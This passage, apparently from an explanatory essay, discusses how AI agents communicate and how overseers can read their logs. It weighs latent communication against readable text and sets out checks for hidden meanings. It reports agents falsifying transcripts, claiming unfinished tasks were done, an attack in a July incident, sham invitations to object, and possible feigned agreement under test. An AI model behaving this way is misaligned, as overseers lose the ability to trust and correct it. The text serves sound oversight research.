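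Even if every message in a log is harmless and clearly written, the log may be unsafe to use as training data for a model with the same base. Developers do train models on text that other models have written, and METR did not investigate whether text from the internal model in the July incident would have been used this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* proposes checking the student, the model trained on the text, instead of the data. The method identifies the trait without access to the training text by comparing the student's weight update with directions that represent particular words in the base model.

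### Whether agents should write in words at all

Some researchers would remove the readable log. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model holds its state as long lists of numbers and that turning this state into words loses part of it. If an agent in state h writes the message f(h), many other states could have led to the same message, so the receiving agent reconstructs a state ĥ that differs slightly from h. Zhou and colleagues add up the squared differences between h and ĥ over a conversation and conclude that the errors build up until the agents' behaviour diverges.

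The first step of this argument is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A sum of squares can't fall as terms are added, so its growth isn't evidence that coordination is getting worse. A listener also doesn't need the speaker's whole state. In the picture game, the word "dog" is enough to pick out the dog. Some of the failures that Zhou and colleagues list would also remain if the agents used a different channel. For example, agents describe tasks as finished without having done them, and they could misreport their work in numbers just as well.

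*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods for latent communication, in which agents pass each other internal numbers instead of text. In CIPHER, the sender passes on a blend of the words it was considering, weighted by their probabilities. An agent undecided between "yes" and "no" could thus convey its uncertainty without choosing a word. Other methods send the internal states of a chosen layer, or the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model can continue a text without processing it again. A receiver given the cache can continue as if it had read everything the sender read.

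Liu argues for latent communication on the grounds of speed and capacity. With text, the sender has to generate every token and the receiver has to process it again, which Liu estimates takes roughly twice as much work as generating the message alone. A token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while one internal state takes up more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of latent communication, because the 40,000 bits measure storage, not useful information, and a message of 2,500 tokens could carry as much. Liu accepts that longer messages carry more and warns that the reported gains can't be ranked because they come from different models and hardware.

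Agents can also learn to communicate with far fewer tokens while still using text. Chen, Yuan and colleagues' trained pair used about a tenth as many tokens as an untrained pair and scored higher. Some of the overhead of communicating in text therefore comes from using more words than necessary.

Liu recommends latent communication when agents work closely together, the user doesn't need to see the messages, the agents share an internal format, and speed is critical. Copies of one model always share an internal format, and they often work closely together on messages the user doesn't need to see. Liu prefers text when people have to oversee the work or agents from different organisations have to understand each other, and describes the field as settling on a mixture, with text for final answers and numbers for the exchanges in between. A supervisor could then read the agents' conclusions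 but not how they reached agreement.

Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that a readable chain of thought is a safeguard worth preserving, because it lets overseers look for bad intentions before a model acts on them. They also suggest that training on outcomes may remove a model's incentive to keep its reasoning legible. They discuss a model's reasoning, but their argument also applies to messages between models. With several agents there is more to oversee, since one agent can ask another to do something that neither would have done alone.

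Readable messages didn't prevent the attack in the July incident. But because the agents had written in words and OpenAI had kept the record, outsiders could later establish who had asked whom for what, despite the jargon. If the agents had exchanged key-value caches, the investigators would have needed special tools to interpret even a request for help. The loss of speed from requiring text is uncertain, and for most systems it has to be measured on the task at hand. Where agents act on real systems without close supervision, a moderate loss seems acceptable.

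### A procedure for reading a log

Even when the messages stay readable, they may not mean what they appear to mean. Four checks help, and a reader can do the first two with only the log.

A good first step is to show outside readers, both people and a model from a different developer, the message and whatever else the receiving agent had seen, then ask them to predict what that agent will do next. Some human-written messages should be included for comparison. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two properties that these readers should judge. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains everything the model needed to reach its output. A legible message can still leave out the decisive point. The paper applies these measures to difficult tasks that a model solves, but does not test models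 that are trying to hide something. Outside readers can also overlook pragmatic drift.

The next step is to compare the apparent meaning with what the agents did. The reader should write down the English reading before looking at the action, because almost any message can seem to fit once the outcome is known. In METR's report, agents used "HOLD" to ask others not to touch something and "owner" for whoever was responsible for it. When one owner stopped responding, another agent hesitated, announced a countdown, and took over only when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Both words meant about what a person would expect here. In another episode, an agent invited objections to a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for them, so the invitation was empty.

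A single episode can mislead, so the reader needs to know what agents do without the message. If agents leave a file alone in 18 of 20 cases after someone posts "HOLD", but also in 17 of 20 cases without it, the message explains almost none of their behaviour. Comparing words with actions can't reveal a private meaning that leads to the same action as the English one. The comparison also depends on an honest record. METR estimated that agents had deliberately falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the cases it found were experiments and easy to spot.

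If the reader can run the agents again, the third check is to paraphrase the messages and see whether the receiving copy still succeeds. A person or an unrelated model should do the rewording, because a copy might preserve the words that carry the private meaning. About 290 rounds with each version of the messages give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in success from 80 to 70 per cent. Success may fall because the receiver depended on a private meaning or because the rewording dropped a useful detail, and the reader can distinguish the two only by examining the failed rounds.

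Rewording messages can reveal private meanings attached to particular words, but not those attached to the choice of what to mention. If a pair of agents has agreed that any remark about Mike's hat means that the picture is dark, "Mike is wearing a hat" conveys this as well as "Mike has a hat". Rewording also doesn't protect against false statements, which stay false in any wording.

The last check is to certify the words that matter most, using the test on shared events from *Verifiable Semantics*. A public record keeps the two agents' verdicts, and the procedure calculates an upper limit on how often they contradict each other, allowing for the small sample. If they never do in k comparisons, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is

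u = 2.71 / (k + 2.71)

With a maximum of 5 per cent, a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass. In 100 comparisons, it can still pass with one contradiction but not with two.

The 72 to 96 per cent reductions in disagreement in simulation are less impressive than they sound. The simulated agents had six colour words, and the 96 per cent figure came from agents whose meanings were random. Those agents disagreed less mainly because they had almost no words left to use. They ended up with an average of 0.2 words in common, and in 95 of 100 runs no words were certified.

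The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model on different moderation labels. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. The labels that failed, "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", are the ones a moderator would most need. Disagreement fell from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent, but that test used 50 events and the two remaining terms, so the lower figure represents no more than two or three contradictions.

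Certification can become outdated because agents keep changing. When the researchers altered one agent's usage partway through a simulation and kept the old list of terms, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Retesting removed the altered word from the list and brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. The method also certifies words one at a time, so two agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" but still differ on "high-risk". It assumes that agents judge honestly during the test, but an agent that recognised the test could feign agreement.

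A more basic weakness of the procedure is that it can't detect a misuse that identical copies share. In the simulation where both agents followed the same rules, disagreement was 2.1 per cent with and without certification, since there were no differences to find. If both agents call children "punks", for example, the word passes, so one of the two parties has to be a person or a set of human judgements. This takes at least 52 comparisons per term, which is practical for the few dozen words on which an important decision depends, such as "approved", "safe" or "finished", but not for a whole vocabulary.
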